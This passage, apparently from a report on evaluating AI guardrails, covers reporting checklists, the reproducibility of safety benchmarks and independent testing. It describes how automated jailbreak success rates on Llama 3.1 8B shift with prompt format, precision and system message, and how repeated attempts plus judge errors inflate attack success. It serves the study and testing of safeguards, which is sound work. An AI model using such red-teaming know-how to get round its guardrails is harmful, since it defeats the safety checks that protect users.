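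A solo builder who asks a friend to test a guardrail can put the best of these terms in a short written agreement. Under the agreement, the friend chooses the test cases and publishes the result by a fixed date. The builder may correct factual errors but can't block the report. In the report, the friend lists anything the builder refused to provide and every change made at the builder's request.

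### What to report

Researchers have already written most of the rules that a report on a guardrail needs. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on REFORMS (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning. Baltes and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines for software engineering studies that involve language models. Beyer and colleagues make recommendations specifically for safety tests, and *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a checklist for the code behind such tests.

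| What to report | Guidance |
|---|---|
| The population the claim covers, and settings where the result may not hold | REFORMS |
| The exact model version, its settings and the date | Baltes and colleagues; Evertz and colleagues |
| The software around the model, and the full text of prompts and rules | Baltes and colleagues |
| Any overlap between development and test cases | REFORMS |
| The number of cases, with an interval for each rate | REFORMS; Beyer and colleagues |
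| Missed harm and wrongful refusals side by side | Beyer and colleagues |
| Who or what labelled the outcomes, and how people checked the labels | Baltes and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues |
| Working code, with the version of every component | REFORMS; Chu and colleagues |

Small differences in some of these items can change the results substantially. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated jailbreak attack on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, while varying the set-up slightly. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the prompt format that Meta recommends, 85% with the format from another common software library, and 71% when the model ran at lower numerical precision. Without the standard system message, a short text placed before the user's prompt, it succeeded 47% of the time. A builder who forgot that message only in the runs with a guardrail could report a 30-point improvement even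 if the guardrail had no effect.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate, because many attacks repeat until a judge labels an answer harmful. If the judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers harmful and its errors are independent, an attack with 60 attempts has a 70% chance of at least one false success. A guardrail that withstands every attempt can then appear to fail on most prompts. Beyer and colleagues recommend allowing for the judge's errors, having people check the apparent successes where possible, and sampling several answers under realistic conditions. Many tests make the model always choose its most probable next word, which most chatbots don't do, and this can make a model seem safer than it is in use.

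Baltes and colleagues also advise including an open model alongside a commercial one. If the company withdraws the commercial model, anyone who has saved the open one can still repeat that part of the test.

Working code is probably the easiest item for builders to skip, because the code already works for them. Chu and colleagues examined 31 published safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection or false statements by models. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each one within four hours, and the study kept the better outcome. Only 39% ran without modification.

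That figure, 12 of 31, includes papers that published no code. By the study's percentages, 24 of the 31 had code. Of these, 12 ran as published, nine ran after changes, and three did not run within the limit. Half of the available code therefore worked without changes, which is better than 12 of 31 but still poor for tests meant to let other people make comparisons. The usual faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the original researchers' computers.

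Repairs to benchmark code can also make results hard to compare. Six of the 27 public repositories could break because of a major update to OpenAI's software library. When the two researchers hit this problem, one rewrote the calls to the library and the other added code that imitated the old version. Both got the benchmarks to run. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the scores differed, so this shows how two teams can end up running different tests under the same name, but it is not evidence that published scores are wrong. A builder can prevent most of these problems by listing exact software versions and including a small example with its expected output.

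### The burden on small builders

Such requirements could silence small builders. Chu and colleagues themselves warn that public judgments about code quality could put unfair pressure on people who work alone or in small teams and still produce valuable research. Beyer and colleagues set out a similar case for small datasets. Attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring thousands of prompts would shut out many university groups. A small test can also be enough when the effect is large. One research group needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often.

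The three designs let developers with small budgets publish, but limit what they can claim. A developer with one incident and no budget can publish the incident and the rule, and state that the rule hasn't been tested. This may help other developers recognize the same failure. With an afternoon and a few dollars, the developer can add a replay. Larger trials are necessary only for larger claims, such as that the guardrail helps others.

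A careful builder may still lose users to a careless one, because "the failure did not recur in ten replays" is weaker advertising than "blocks 90% of dangerous commands". A large company can also afford the trial needed to support the stronger claim. Shared test cases and joint trials would reduce this disadvantage. It would also help if users asked every builder what the 90% is a percentage of.

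### Badly designed outside tests

Independent tests can also be badly designed. An outsider can use too few cases, leave out the baseline or choose a single unusual setting as easily as a builder can. Outsiders may also install the product wrongly, or test a version that nobody uses, as Wu and colleagues did when they ran auto mode with other companies' models. Independence removes only the bias that comes from the tester's stake in a good result. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of embedded evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

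The requirements in the table of claims therefore apply to outsiders too, and builders can help meet them. Before the test, the builder can supply a few cases with known answers so the tester can confirm that the guardrail is running as intended. The builder can also comment on the plan before anyone has seen results and can tell which choices would make the guardrail look good. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, and some of these changes improved their methods.

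When a builder and an outsider still get different results, they can exchange cases, with the outsider running the builder's cases on its own installation. If the score matches the builder's, the installation is probably sound, and the original difference comes from the choice of cases or the definition of harm. If it doesn't match, the two set-ups differ in some way, such as by model version or because one lacks a system message.
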